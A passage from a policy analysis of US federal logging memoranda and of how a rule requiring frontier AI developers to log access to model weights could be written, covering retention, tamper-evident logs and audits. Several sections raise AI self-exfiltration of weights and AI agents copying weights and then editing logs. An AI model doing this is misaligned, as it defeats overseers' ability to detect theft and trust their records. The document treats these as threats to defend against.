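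Zorz notes that CISA is also wary of centralisation for its own sake. If moving logs to one place would strip out context or delay them, an agency may be better off leaving them where they are, under common rules. This is reasonable for departments with many bureaus, but it makes the top-level SOC dependent on access rights and network links that have to work during an attack. Some departments may still find centralisation easier. The Department of Agriculture, the largest agency to reach EL3, credited consolidating its SOCs for that result.

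The guidance says that when agencies use AI to sort alerts or reconstruct events, they should treat its output as derived from the logs, keep the link to the original entries and leave consequential decisions to people. When agencies run their own AI systems, Barmettler reports, they should log users' prompts, the system's instructions and outputs, the decisions and actions of AI agents, and the lineage of the model. Those records would help show what an AI system did, but reading or copying its files falls under the ordinary activity of identifying access to data.

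M-26-14 says that agencies "must adhere" to the LRA, but the LRA is a set of design questions, which are difficult to adhere to. In practice, each agency is probably bound by its own logging plan, because the coverage score counts the logs that the plan requires. An agency whose plan requires few logs will find it easier to score well, provided it satisfies the baseline. Agencies must submit their plans to OMB and CISA, but M-26-14 does not require either to approve them.

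### The dates

The publication of the LRA started the clock for agencies. Skinner (2026), in *New Federal Logging Mandate Explicitly Requires OT and IoT Visibility*, gives the resulting dates:

- 18 November 2026: logging plans due
- 18 December 2026: level 1
- 16 February 2027: level 2
- 6 July 2027: level 3

By early December 2026, neither OMB nor CISA had announced how many plans had arrived, and the press had not reported a figure. The first maturity results were still to come.

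Agencies have only 30 days between submitting a plan and reaching level 1. Level 2 requires logs to be retrievable for 12 months, but if an agency started logging a source when the LRA appeared, it will have only about six months of entries by the level 2 deadline. Assessors will therefore have to check the storage settings rather than the logs, as with the old 30-month rule.

Funding may again be a problem. All four dates fall in fiscal year 2027, and Congress was already considering the President's budget for that year in April 2026, a month before the memorandum. Agencies therefore have to pay for the work from budgets they requested under the old rules. Lower storage costs will help agencies that had been trying to comply with M-21-31, but those that had done little may still need new money.

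CISA has to support agencies with advice, training and sometimes direct help. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* that CISA was rebuilding after staffing cuts and planned to spend a year reviewing its services. CISA also has to re-evaluate the LRA at least once a year. After each update, agencies have 30 days to revise their plans, 60 days to be at level 2 and 120 days to be at level 3. A small correction would cause little trouble, but a substantial new requirement could push systems below level 3 before agencies can buy the equipment to meet it.

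### Rescinding first and guiding later

OMB cancelled M-21-31 on the day it issued the new memorandum, three months before the LRA appeared. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected that this gave agencies a reason not to budget for logging or prioritize it for six months or more. "Moving from that to nothing is not ideal," he said in CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging*. He saw no reason OMB could not have released the memorandum and the LRA together. Leiserson had worked on cyber policy in the Biden administration, which issued M-21-31.

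Leiserson was right about the incentive, because no agency had to reach any level until 18 December, 210 days after the rescission. "Nothing" is a little strong, though, since the new baseline and the duty to share logs after a compromise were in the text from the first day. The timing also made budgeting for the following year awkward. Agencies usually send OMB their requests around September, so they had only a few weeks to work out what the LRA would cost them.

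John Harmon of Elastic, which sells software for storing and searching logs, welcomed the new memorandum. He told CyberScoop that it focused agencies on detecting attacks in real time and let them build logging systems to suit their missions. Elastic's *From M-21-31 to M-26-14* adds that agencies had struggled to follow the old structure without unsustainable costs and too many separate tools. Elastic has a commercial interest in agencies' redesigning their logging, but agency officials had told GAO much the same about costs.

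The two positions are compatible, since Harmon defended the content of the new rule and Leiserson criticised the order of events. OMB could have offered the same flexibility while keeping the old requirements for criticality level 0 logs in force until 18 December. That would have added little work for agencies, because they need most of those logs for the eleven activities anyway.

The harm from the gap is harder to judge. There is no public evidence that any agency switched off useful logs during it. Many agencies were already years behind on M-21-31 and had faced no penalty, so keeping it in force for those few months might have changed little. The greater risk was probably to agencies still spending money to catch up, such as OPM. The rescission removed the federal deadline behind OPM's phased plan while the work was under way.

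## What frontier AI developers must already record about access to weights

OMB's memoranda do not cover a frontier developer's own servers. An EU code of practice and laws in California, New York and Illinois deal with the security of model weights, but none of them requires a developer to log weight access, meaning any reading, copying, moving, decrypting or loading of the weights by a person, program or AI agent. The EU code comes closest because it calls for an inventory of copies and alerts about some kinds of copying. The state laws mostly require a developer to publish a plan for protecting its weights and follow it.

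A duty to publish a plan is different from a duty to keep records. Regulators and the public can learn from a plan what the developer intends to do, and having to write one may well improve the developer's security. But after a suspected theft, investigators need to know which accounts opened the weights on which days, and they can get that only from records made at the time.

### Inventories and alerts under the EU code

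The EU's AI Act requires companies to protect their most capable general-purpose models adequately against cyberattack. The EU's *Code of Practice*, finalized on 10 July 2025, offers one way to show compliance. Signing it is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has met its obligations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

Signatories commit to protecting a model's weights, which the Code calls parameters, until they release them publicly or securely delete them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Four security measures in the Code's appendix relate to access records.

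| Measure in the Code | What an investigator could learn from it | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored" | Where the known copies are | Who opened or copied them |
| Access management on those devices, "with alerts in case of copying to unmanaged devices" | That someone copied weights to, say, a personal laptop | Copies to another of the company's own servers, and any reading without copying |
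| Authorisation of "only required software and persons", checked at least every six months | Who was allowed to use the weights | Who actually did |
| Endpoint or intrusion detection software on all networks and devices | Activity that the software flagged as suspicious | Access by an authorised account that looked normal |

A developer that takes these measures will probably produce some access logs, because most access control and detection software writes them. But the Code does not require the developer to keep the logs for any period, check them against hashes or include particular fields. A developer could therefore delete its logs after a week and still have every measure in the table in place.

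Signatories may also replace a listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective. The registry's objective is "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters". A regulator could reasonably argue that a company cannot account for its copies without knowing who made them, but this is harder to argue because the Code does not mention access logs.

The protection a signatory needs depends on its "Security Goal", which names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover insiders and non-state groups. The Code describes such a group as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Insiders include AI models that try to copy their own weights, a threat that many older security rules don't cover. The goal covers a foreign intelligence service like the one behind SolarWinds only if the signatory counts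 it among the "other expected threat actors". A signatory that leaves such services out has less reason to keep logs for long, even though the SolarWinds attackers stayed hidden for months.

### What the EU's AI Office receives

A signatory must normally give the European Commission's AI Office a report on a model by the time it puts the model on the market. The report describes the Security Goal, all the security measures and how they meet it. It must also justify any departure from the listed measures. The signatory may redact the report only where national security law requires.

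This gives the AI Office a fuller account than the public gets, but the account is still the company's own. An official can read that a registry of copies exists but cannot tell from the report whether it matches the copies on the servers. The Code calls for independent security reviews only if the company's internal expertise is inadequate, and then "as appropriate".

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It could presumably request access logs if they bear on whether a company has protected its model. But it can only get logs that the company made and still has, so these powers do not fill the gap in the Code.

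Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if it hurt nobody, within five days of learning, or suspecting with reasonable likelihood, that their model was involved. The Code explicitly includes "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", which it defines as the model itself or an unauthorised actor accessing the weights or transferring them from secure storage. In the first report, signatories must give the incident's start and end dates and the chain of events leading to it "to the best of their knowledge", so a company without access logs could comply by reporting that it does not know.

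The signatory must keep its documentation of an incident for at least five years. This probably covers log entries collected for the investigation, but the duty starts only once someone has noticed the incident, which would probably have been too late in the case of Microsoft's stolen signing key.

### What the state laws require developers to publish

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its planning and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028.

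All three laws require large frontier developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", a document about how they manage catastrophic risks. It must cover, among other things, "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". California and Illinois require the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" this subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it, which may produce somewhat fuller frameworks.

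The laws do not mention logs or access records in this connection, and their wording leaves two further questions open for anyone who wants to build on it:

- They do not define "unreleased". The word could cover any weights that the developer has not made public, including those of a model that millions of people use through a website. It could also mean only the weights of models that are not yet on the market. The broader reading makes more sense, because a popular model is just as worth stealing, but a developer could argue for the other.
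- They refer to "modification or transfer". An employee who loads the weights on the company's own servers and runs the model for private purposes, without the usual safeguards, neither modifies nor transfers them. A plan could leave out that kind of access and still address everything in the sentence.

Developers must also comply with the frameworks they publish, so a developer that promises to log all weight access has to do it. If a large developer breaks its own framework, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. M-21-31, by contrast, required a long list of logs but set no penalty for noncompliance.

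This arrangement gives developers a reason to promise little, because a commitment to keep complete access logs for three years is much easier to break than a statement that the company "monitors access to sensitive assets." New York's demand for detail limits this somewhat. Developers in all three states may also redact their published plans to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, and details of a logging system are an obvious candidate.

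A developer that redacts a plan must keep the unredacted information for five years, twice as long as M-21-31 required for event logs. This requirement applies to the description of the security practices, and there is no minimum retention period for the logs themselves.

### When a theft is reportable

All three state laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents". California allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

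The definition includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign company copies the weights and uses the model to build its own products, the developer does not have to report the theft under this part. It might have to under another part, for example if a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. In most cases, though, the state would learn of a theft only after someone had been hurt, and only if the developer could connect the injury to the stolen weights.

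Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, proposed a broader definition in its June 2026 recommendations for federal policy, which would count any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is injured. Under either definition, a developer first has to discover the theft, which would often require access logs.

### Who is covered

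The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework. Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 to do so in 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law firm also says the laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, wherever the company is based.

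The threshold measures how much computing went into a model, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous its theft would be. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, some of the weights most worth protecting could fall below it. Anthropic raised this possibility and suggested that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make sense.

New York can adapt its law more easily than the others. The office that administers it, within the Department of Financial Services, may adopt rules to implement the Act and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". It could therefore probably require developers to state publicly which access logs they keep. It is less clear whether the office could order them to keep particular logs, because the examples in the text all concern giving information to the office or the public.

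### The Illinois audits

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the section on frameworks. According to DLA Piper (2026), no other AI law in the United States requires a third-party audit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators removed such a requirement from New York's bill. California's legislators also dropped a plan for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

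Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must get access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. These materials could include access logs. The developer may insist that the auditor work on its premises, and may restrict taking notes or removing copies.

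The framework determines what the auditor can test. If the developer has promised to log every decryption of its weights, the auditor can ask to see the entries for a given day. If the framework contains only general statements, the auditor can assess whether the developer's internal controls are sensible but has no specific promise about logs to check. The audit therefore makes a detailed framework more credible, but it also gives developers another reason to keep theirs vague.

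The auditor's report must explain how the auditor worked and what kind of information the developer supplied. Readers should therefore be able to tell whether the auditor examined logs or, like GAO, relied mainly on documents and interviews. That could be more useful than the verdict, which may be only that the developer has "substantially complied".

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The law exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public disclosure, so legislators seem to have expected that the state might sometimes have one. But the audit provisions do not require the developer to provide it. Normally, the auditor may be the only outsider who sees how the developer protects its weights.

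### Federal rules and proposals

The federal government has so far taken a voluntary approach to frontier models. Crowell & Moring report that an executive order sets up this voluntary regime and leaves it to the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much training compute brings a model under the regime.

A Republican and a Democrat in Congress have released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act". According to DLA Piper, it would have the federal government license and oversee independent verification organisations, which large developers would hire as auditors. Virginia has told its officials to study whether a similar system would be feasible. Licensing would address a weakness in the Illinois law, which lets developers choose their auditors without state approval. But licensed auditors would still need a rule specifying which records developers must keep.

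If a developer keeps a copy of its weights on a system it runs for a federal agency, M-26-14 covers access to that copy. It does not cover the same weights on the developer's training servers, where many more employees and AI agents may be able to reach them.

### RAND's security levels and Anthropic's plan for logs

Developers and regulators often describe weight security using five levels that RAND, a research organisation, published in 2024. The levels run from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. SL4 should withstand more routine operations by leading state hackers. The EU *Code of Practice* names RAND's work as an example of guidance that a signatory can compare its measures with, but does not require any particular level.

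Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry once models pass certain capability thresholds. These include the ability to replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and the ability to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following these industry-wide recommendations on its own.

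In its own plan, under the heading "eyes on everything", the company intends to "comprehensively gather, centralize, and maintain logs for all critical AI-development activities". It would then use AI to search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. The plan goes further than the EU code or the state laws, and it resembles the central collection in M-21-31 combined with the continuous monitoring in M-26-14.

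The plan's logging would probably capture much weight access, since researchers and AI agents constantly load and copy weights during development. But loading a finished model to serve customers, or restoring it from a backup, may not count as a "critical AI-development activity", even though either one puts the weights where someone could take them. The plan sets no retention period and does not explain how the company would protect the logs from alteration.

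Protecting logs from alteration is particularly important here because some of the insiders are AI systems. In the same policy, Anthropic warns that much of the key evidence about advanced models may be suspect because AI systems could have manipulated it. An AI agent with access to both the weights and the logs could in principle copy the weights and edit the logs, and the model that searches the logs may be closely related to that agent. CISA advises agencies to keep the original log entries that any AI analysis is based on, which seems at least as relevant to a frontier developer.

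The legal force of the plan is also uncertain. Anthropic says its safety roadmap contains public goals against which it will grade itself, "not hard commitments." To comply with California's SB 53, it has published a separate framework that also covers how it protects its weights. If the promise to keep logs appears only in the voluntary policy, dropping it would probably not break the law's rule that a developer must follow its framework. The company would still have to avoid materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

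Anthropic also plans to publish risk reports that include the state of its logging and any noteworthy findings, and to have at least one outside expert review them. Unlike an ordinary reader, the reviewer could question the company's account, but the plan does not commit Anthropic to letting the reviewer inspect the logs themselves.

Anthropic's proposals for future law still rely on developers describing their own security. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that developers secure their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, and publicly describe their security programme at a high level.

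### The existing duties compared

The table applies the same questions to each instrument. "Not mentioned" means that its provisions on weight security do not address the point.

| Instrument | Are weight-access records required? | For how long? | Protected against alteration? | Open to any outsider? | Checked by whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No, but a registry of copies and alerts for copying to unmanaged devices | No period for logs. Incident documents for five years | The registry must be "secure". Not mentioned for logs | The AI Office gets a description and can request information | The AI Office. Outside security reviewers if internal expertise is inadequate |
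| California SB 53 | No, only a published plan | No period for logs. Redacted parts of the plan for five years | Not mentioned | The public sees the redacted plan | No outside auditor |
| New York RAISE Act | No, only a published plan | Same as California | Not mentioned | The public sees the redacted plan | No outside auditor. The attorney general can sue |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, only a published plan | Same as California. Audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years | Not mentioned | The auditor, for materials "reasonably necessary" | An independent auditor every year from 2028 |
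| Anthropic's policy (voluntary) | Planned, for "critical AI-development activities" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | An outside reviewer sees the risk report | The company, using AI |

A hypothetical case shows how these duties would work together. A developer is subject to all three state laws, has signed the EU Code, and has adopted the measures the Code lists. In March 2028, one of its engineers copies the weights of an unreleased model to a personal laptop. Because of those measures, the developer's software raises an alert, but nobody reads it, as happened at the federal agency in July 2024. In September 2029, a foreign company releases a model that behaves suspiciously like the stolen one, and the developer begins to investigate.

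Once the developer suspects a theft with reasonable likelihood, it has five days to report to the AI Office. It does not have to tell California, New York or Illinois unless someone has died or been injured, or another part of their definition of a reportable incident applies. The registry of copies does not list the laptop, because the engineer never registered it. The list of authorised users includes the engineer and everyone else who worked on the model.

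To find out who made the copy, the investigators need the alert or the access log from 18 months earlier. The developer may have kept them voluntarily. If it deleted them after 90 days, it broke none of these rules unless it had promised in its framework to keep them longer. The Illinois auditor's report on the developer's controls in 2028 would probably still be on file.

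## How a mandate to log access to weights could be written

Investigators of such a theft can count on having the log from 18 months earlier only if a rule requires it. Published proposals settle only parts of such a rule, so most of the preferences below are inferences from the federal record. A drafter who weighs cost or secrecy differently could reasonably choose otherwise.

### A statute, a contract or a licence

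A contract is the quickest route because Congress would not have to act. An agency that buys a model could require the seller to log access to the weights wherever the seller keeps them. But a developer can refuse the contract, and the clause would cover only models that the government buys. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the highest of RAND's five security levels, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect that as AI comes close to automating AI research, a model's value will come more from its developer's own research than from serving customers. If so, the weights most worth stealing may belong to a model that its developer does not sell.

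A licence would cover those models too, because a developer could not train or run them without permission. It would also let the government stop a company that refused to keep records. But a regulator would rarely use such a drastic penalty over missing logs, and a dispute about licensing AI development could delay the much smaller logging rule for years.

The remaining option is a statute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes that laws on frontier AI development apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. This suits logging, since one company may keep many models in the same storage and can record access to all of them with the same system. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a bill called the FRONTIER Act would set up a public federal registry of large developers and make unauthorised access to weights a critical safety incident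 even if it harmed nobody. A logging duty would fit in the same bill, since the duty to report such incidents depends on it.

The best choice is probably a short statute that sets the duty to log, the retention period and the penalties, and leaves the technical details to an agency's rules. M-21-31 had its 58 rows of log types in the memorandum itself, and OMB later replaced the whole document.

Congress should also not override state laws until the federal logging rules are ready. Otherwise, it would repeat OMB's mistake of rescinding M-21-31 three months before CISA's guidance was ready. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed federal framework specified the pre-emption of state laws in much more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the bodies that would assess developers.

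### Which developers, copies and hosts

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as the largest frontier developers. A law could reasonably define this group by the states' revenue threshold of $500 million.

Choosing which models to cover is harder. Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, each company designates its own "covered models" based on their capabilities. This is flexible, but it has the same weakness as M-26-14, which measures an agency's coverage against a plan the agency wrote. A developer that designated few models would have little to log. A safer rule would cover every model above the states' threshold of 10^26 operations, plus any other model the developer singles out for special protection. It could exempt a model once anyone can download an equally capable one, much as the EU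 code does.

The rule also has to specify which copies it covers. *65,000 nodes and counting* (Bradstock and Różacki, 2024), written by two Google managers, puts the most advanced models at close to 2 trillion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, such a model takes up about 4 terabytes. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, it takes up about 1 terabyte and may lose only a little of its ability, so a thief might prefer the compressed copy.

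| Kind of copy | Cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Yes | They are the main target |
| Checkpoints, the copies a training run saves as it goes | Yes | A late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model |
| Compressed copies | Yes | They are easier to move |
| Fine-tuned copies, which the developer has trained further for some purpose | Yes | They contain a full set of weights |
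| Adapters, small files of changes to a model | No | They are useless without the original weights |
| Any part of a covered copy | Yes | Otherwise an intruder could take the model in pieces |

Many of these copies are on other companies' machines. Some of the five developers mainly rent their computing power, according to Epoch AI, and RAND's lowest security level assumes that a developer keeps its weights primarily with standard cloud providers. In 2023, the Commerce Department ran into the problem of depending on a provider's choice of logs.

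The duty to log access should therefore fall on the developer, which would have to write it into its contracts with hosts. The logs should cover access by the host's own staff. Young's memo required this only for Google's cloud, where agencies had to keep the Access Transparency log, which records what Google's employees do with a customer's data. The memo's lists of required logs for Amazon and Microsoft included no equivalent.

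### Why the cluster logs matter more here

M-21-31 put container cluster events at criticality level 3, the lowest. That may have made sense for a typical agency, but frontier developers run much of their work on such clusters. Most of the public evidence concerns Kubernetes, a program that starts containers and assigns them to machines. AWS's *Amazon EKS enables ultra scale AI/ML workloads* reports that Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Kubernetes service and operates some of that service's largest production clusters. The service now allows up to 100,000 machines in one cluster. Google Cloud's conference session *How OpenAI builds Kubernetes GPU clusters* covers how OpenAI runs its models across many machines at Google. InfoQ's *Google Announces GKE Agent Sandbox and Hypercluster at Next '26* (2026) reports Google's claim that its Kubernetes service handles AI work for its 50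 largest customers, including the largest builders of frontier models.

These statements come from companies that sell the service, and they don't give the share of each developer's work that runs on it. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about the design of AI supercomputers, calls it a myth that AI companies all use Kubernetes. Some train their models with Slurm, a scheduler from scientific computing. But Lockwood also lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI among those that use Kubernetes for training.

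The cluster's records connect a read of the weights to a person. The storage log may show only that a service account shared by many jobs read the file. The cluster log can show which job read it, who started that job and which machines it ran on. A weight-access rule should therefore put these records at the top of its list. It should require "the scheduler's record of each job" without naming a product, so that it also covers Slurm and any future replacements.

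### What counts as access

Thiergart and colleagues name four kinds of work that need direct access to weights: training, fine-tuning, inference (running the model) and mechanistic interpretability (studying its internal workings). They do not list sending a prompt to a model that is already running. A weight-access rule should also exclude prompts, since logging them would add a vast number of records about people who never access the weight files.

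A rule could cover only access by people. This would keep the log short, but programs probably make most of the reads at a frontier developer, and an intruder could use a program's account. At the other extreme, the rule could require an entry for every request to storage. A program that reads a 4-terabyte model in 8-megabyte pieces makes 500,000 requests per load. At 20,000 loads a day, that would create 10 billion entries, not far below the 13 billion that one federal agency told GAO it collected.

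A better rule would require the developer to write one record each time anyone or anything loads, reads, copies, moves, decrypts, exports or deletes a covered copy, and to include the total amount of data involved. The developer would also record each attempt that the system refused. The list of operations should include decryption because M-21-31's general cloud row left it out.

Three cases need explicit wording.

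AI agents should have their own identities, and each record should also name the person responsible for the agent. M-21-31 did not require behaviour monitoring of non-human accounts until EL3, which would be far too late in a rule on model weights. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no single format for logging agents' behaviour has been widely adopted, so the regulator would have to specify the contents itself. The paper also notes that an audit trail records what an agent does but cannot verify that its intent was legitimate. Recording the approval behind each access would help a little, because an analyst could compare what the agent did with what someone had allowed.

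The mandate should also require an immediate alert whenever anyone uses an emergency account. Experts told RAND that even well-defended systems may give a few people, for example in legal or operations departments, "break glass" access to all the relevant encryption keys.

The last case is the physical transfer of weights. Thiergart and colleagues would limit how fast data can leave the most protected systems, so large transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. No server will log a person carrying a drive to another building, so the staff who hand it over would have to record the transfer manually. Young accepted manual entries for one category of container log, which is a modest precedent.

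### A sample record

In the invented record below, an AI agent loads an unreleased model in order to test it.

| Field | Value | What it tells an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 48112907 | A gap in the numbers means that a record is missing |
| Time | 2027-03-09T21:40:16.208Z | When the operation began |
| Operation | LOAD | What the agent did with the weights |
| Result | Allowed | Whether the system permitted it |
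| Actor | agent-eval-17, AI agent | Which account made the request, and what kind of account it is |
| Responsible person | m.okafor | Who started the agent |
| Approval | A-20871, given by t.lind, 64 machines, expires 2027-03-10 | What somebody else had allowed |
| Job | cluster-4/663120 | Where to look in the cluster's log |
| Program | SHA-256 hash of the program file | Whether the agent ran the approved software |
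| Copy | Model K, checkpoint 41, copy 2 | Which weights the agent loaded |
| New copy | None, memory only | Whether the inventory needs another entry |
| Amount read | 4.0 of 4.0 terabytes | Whether the agent took all of it |
| Source | storage-east/vault-2 | Where the weights were |
| Destination | 64 machines in cluster-4 | Where they went |
| Key | key-0093, identifier only | Which key decrypted them |
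| Network session | s-51b7e0 | Where to look in the network records |

RAND includes an access log in its lowest security level, but the log needs to show only which account accessed the weights and when. An investigator with only that information could not tell the account's owner from an intruder with the owner's password.

The approval field makes the record much more useful because a developer could match every load against a list of approved jobs. If the agent loaded the weights onto a 65th machine, or Lind had never approved the job, the software could raise an alert without having to guess what is normal. The Cyber Safety Review Board suggested something similar after the 2023 email theft, with alerts for tokens that Microsoft's own systems would not have produced. The approval has to come from a second person, because the intruder could otherwise approve the job too. Thiergart and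 colleagues already call for two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive weights.

### Fifty megabytes a day

Nobody outside the developers knows how often they load their weights, so any estimate depends on assumptions. Suppose a developer's machines load covered weights 20,000 times a day, people and programs read them another 5,000 times, and each record takes up 2 kilobytes. The log then grows by 50 megabytes a day and reaches about 46 gigabytes after 30 months. Storing all 46 gigabytes would cost less than a dollar a month at the price assumed earlier for agencies' active storage, $20 per terabyte per month.

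Storing the log would be inexpensive even if these assumptions were far off. If each load produced a separate record for each of 64 machines, the log would grow by only 2.6 gigabytes a day, and storing thirty months of it would cost about $47 a month. The number of loads will vary from day to day, partly because crashed jobs have to load their weights again. According to Lockwood, one failed machine brings down a whole training job under Slurm, whereas a typical Kubernetes setup restarts only the part that failed. A sudden rise in loads may therefore be due only to faulty hardware.

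To follow weights after a program has read them, investigators also need records of what else ran on the machine and where it sent data. These take far more storage than the access records. If 100,000 machines each produce 100 megabytes of them a day, the developer has to store 10 terabytes a day, 200,000 times as much as for the access records.

| Yearly cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
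| Storing the access records | 30 months of records, all in active storage | $11 |
| Storing network and process records | 12 months active at $20 per terabyte per month, 18 months cold at $4 | $1.1 million |
| Searching them with a SIEM | $1 per gigabyte | $3.7 million |
| Analysts | Three on duty at all times, which takes about 15 people at $300,000 each | $4.5 million |
| Total | | $9.3 million |

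Staff account for nearly half of the total, and their share could easily be higher. If the software flagged 1 percent of the 25,000 daily records, analysts would have 250 alerts to check. At 15 minutes each, that is 62.5 hours of work a day, and three analysts on duty around the clock provide only 72. If the software first cleared every machine load that matched an approved job, 50 alerts would remain, or 12.5 hours of work.

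*Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, government cyber agencies' guide for practitioners, advises organisations to weigh the visibility each log provides against the cost of maintaining and analysing it. By that test, every access record should go to the SIEM. Most network and process records could stay in cheaper storage until investigators need them.

### How long to keep the records

At a storage cost of a dollar a month, the minimum retention period for access records can be longer than M-26-14's one year or even M-21-31's 30 months. The OCC and signing-key cases show why a longer period is useful.

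The Board's proposal for signing keys is a better model, because it links the retention period to the life of the secret. A developer could keep the access records for as long as a model remains covered and for at least two years afterwards. On the assumptions above, ten years of records would take up only about 180 gigabytes. Network and process records are expensive enough to justify a shorter period. A reasonable period would be thirty months for machines that handle weights and M-26-14's one year for everything else.

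M-21-31 required agencies to make sure they could replay the original log, and a developer should likewise keep the original record as well as the SIEM's version. OMB and the National Archives ended up with different retention periods for the same logs. Access records also name employees, and privacy laws may require a company to delete personal data it no longer needs. The statute should therefore state how long developers must keep the records and why, so that they do not face conflicting requirements.

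### Who holds the records and who can see them

The strongest form of oversight would be a live feed of every developer's access records to a government agency, but it would probably improve detection less than one might expect. The State Department's analysts caught the 2023 email theft because they knew what was normal in their own department. Officials watching five companies from outside would struggle to tell which of 25,000 daily accesses were unusual.

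A feed would also carry serious risks. The records would show how many models a developer is training, how large its clusters are and when a new model is nearly ready. They would also show an attacker where each copy of the weights is, which accounts can reach it and who approves access. RAND warns that attackers can reach an organisation's data through any outside party that holds it, and cites the 2022 breach of the login company Okta, which gave one group access to 366 companies. A government store of every developer's records would be a similar target, and in 2026 CISA had to deal with a leak of its own administrative keys.

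But leaving everything to the developer would mean trusting the company most embarrassed by a theft to report what its records show. A middle course seems best:

- The developer holds the records, in a system run by staff who have no access to the weights themselves.
- An independent auditor inspects them on the developer's premises, as the Illinois law already allows for other materials.
- CISA and the FBI get the relevant records within 24 hours of a request if there is a known or suspected theft.
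- Once a year, the developer hands over a sample as an exercise, so that a real request does not fail for lack of a procedure.

The third point follows M-26-14, whose limit on requests suits private companies better than M-21-31's open-ended duty, provided the government can act on its own suspicion. If only the developer could declare a suspected theft, it could avoid sharing records by never declaring one. The requesting agency should have to give its reasons in writing, and the statute should exempt the records from public disclosure. Vought also requires CISA and the FBI to follow any legal restrictions on agencies' data or to work out an accommodation. A similar clause could protect trade secrets by letting officials read the most sensitive records on site.

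Information should also flow the other way. Federal News Network reported that GAO named limits on sharing threat information as one of three main obstacles to agencies' readiness. If one developer finds an intruder, the others need to know quickly which network addresses and tools to look for. They can search their own logs for these without seeing anyone else's.

### Protection against alteration

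Hashing alone is not enough if an intruder can also reach the stored hashes. A better method is an append-only log with a Merkle tree, which combines the records' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single short code remains. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends such a log for grant evaluation, so that anyone can detect whether an entry was later deleted or changed. A developer could send the code to its regulator every hour. The code discloses nothing about the records, but if anyone later altered one of them, the log would no longer produce the same code. This protects a record only once the regulator has the code, and it cannot prevent someone from switching off the logging or writing a false record. The rule should therefore also require numbered records and an alert for any gap. No person or AI agent with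 access to the weights should be able to change the log or its settings.

### Scores, deadlines and penalties

A weight-access rule should measure compliance in percentages, as M-26-14 does, rather than in all-or-nothing grades like M-21-31's. But it should not copy M-26-14's way of counting, which can penalise an agency for finding a forgotten server. A developer's score should be the percentage of all known copies of the weights for which it logs access, and the total should include any copies that the developer missed and an auditor found.

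That still measures only whether logging exists. To find out whether it works, the auditor could read the weights at random times and by randomly chosen routes, then look for each read in the log. A system that records only 95 percent of reads has just under a 5 percent chance (0.95 to the 59th power) of recording 59 test reads in a row. An auditor who finds all 59 can therefore be 95 percent confident that the system records at least 95 percent of such reads. The auditor should also note how soon someone looked at each alert. The test's main limit is that it covers only routes the auditor knows about.

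The regulator could take some of its checks from CISA's Logging Reference Architecture. Zorz reports that CISA has encouraged operators of critical infrastructure to use the document as a benchmark, and two of its appendices are in effect free assessment tools.

Both federal memoranda allowed only short periods for much of the work. The timetable below does not start until the technical rules are final, and its first step is small.

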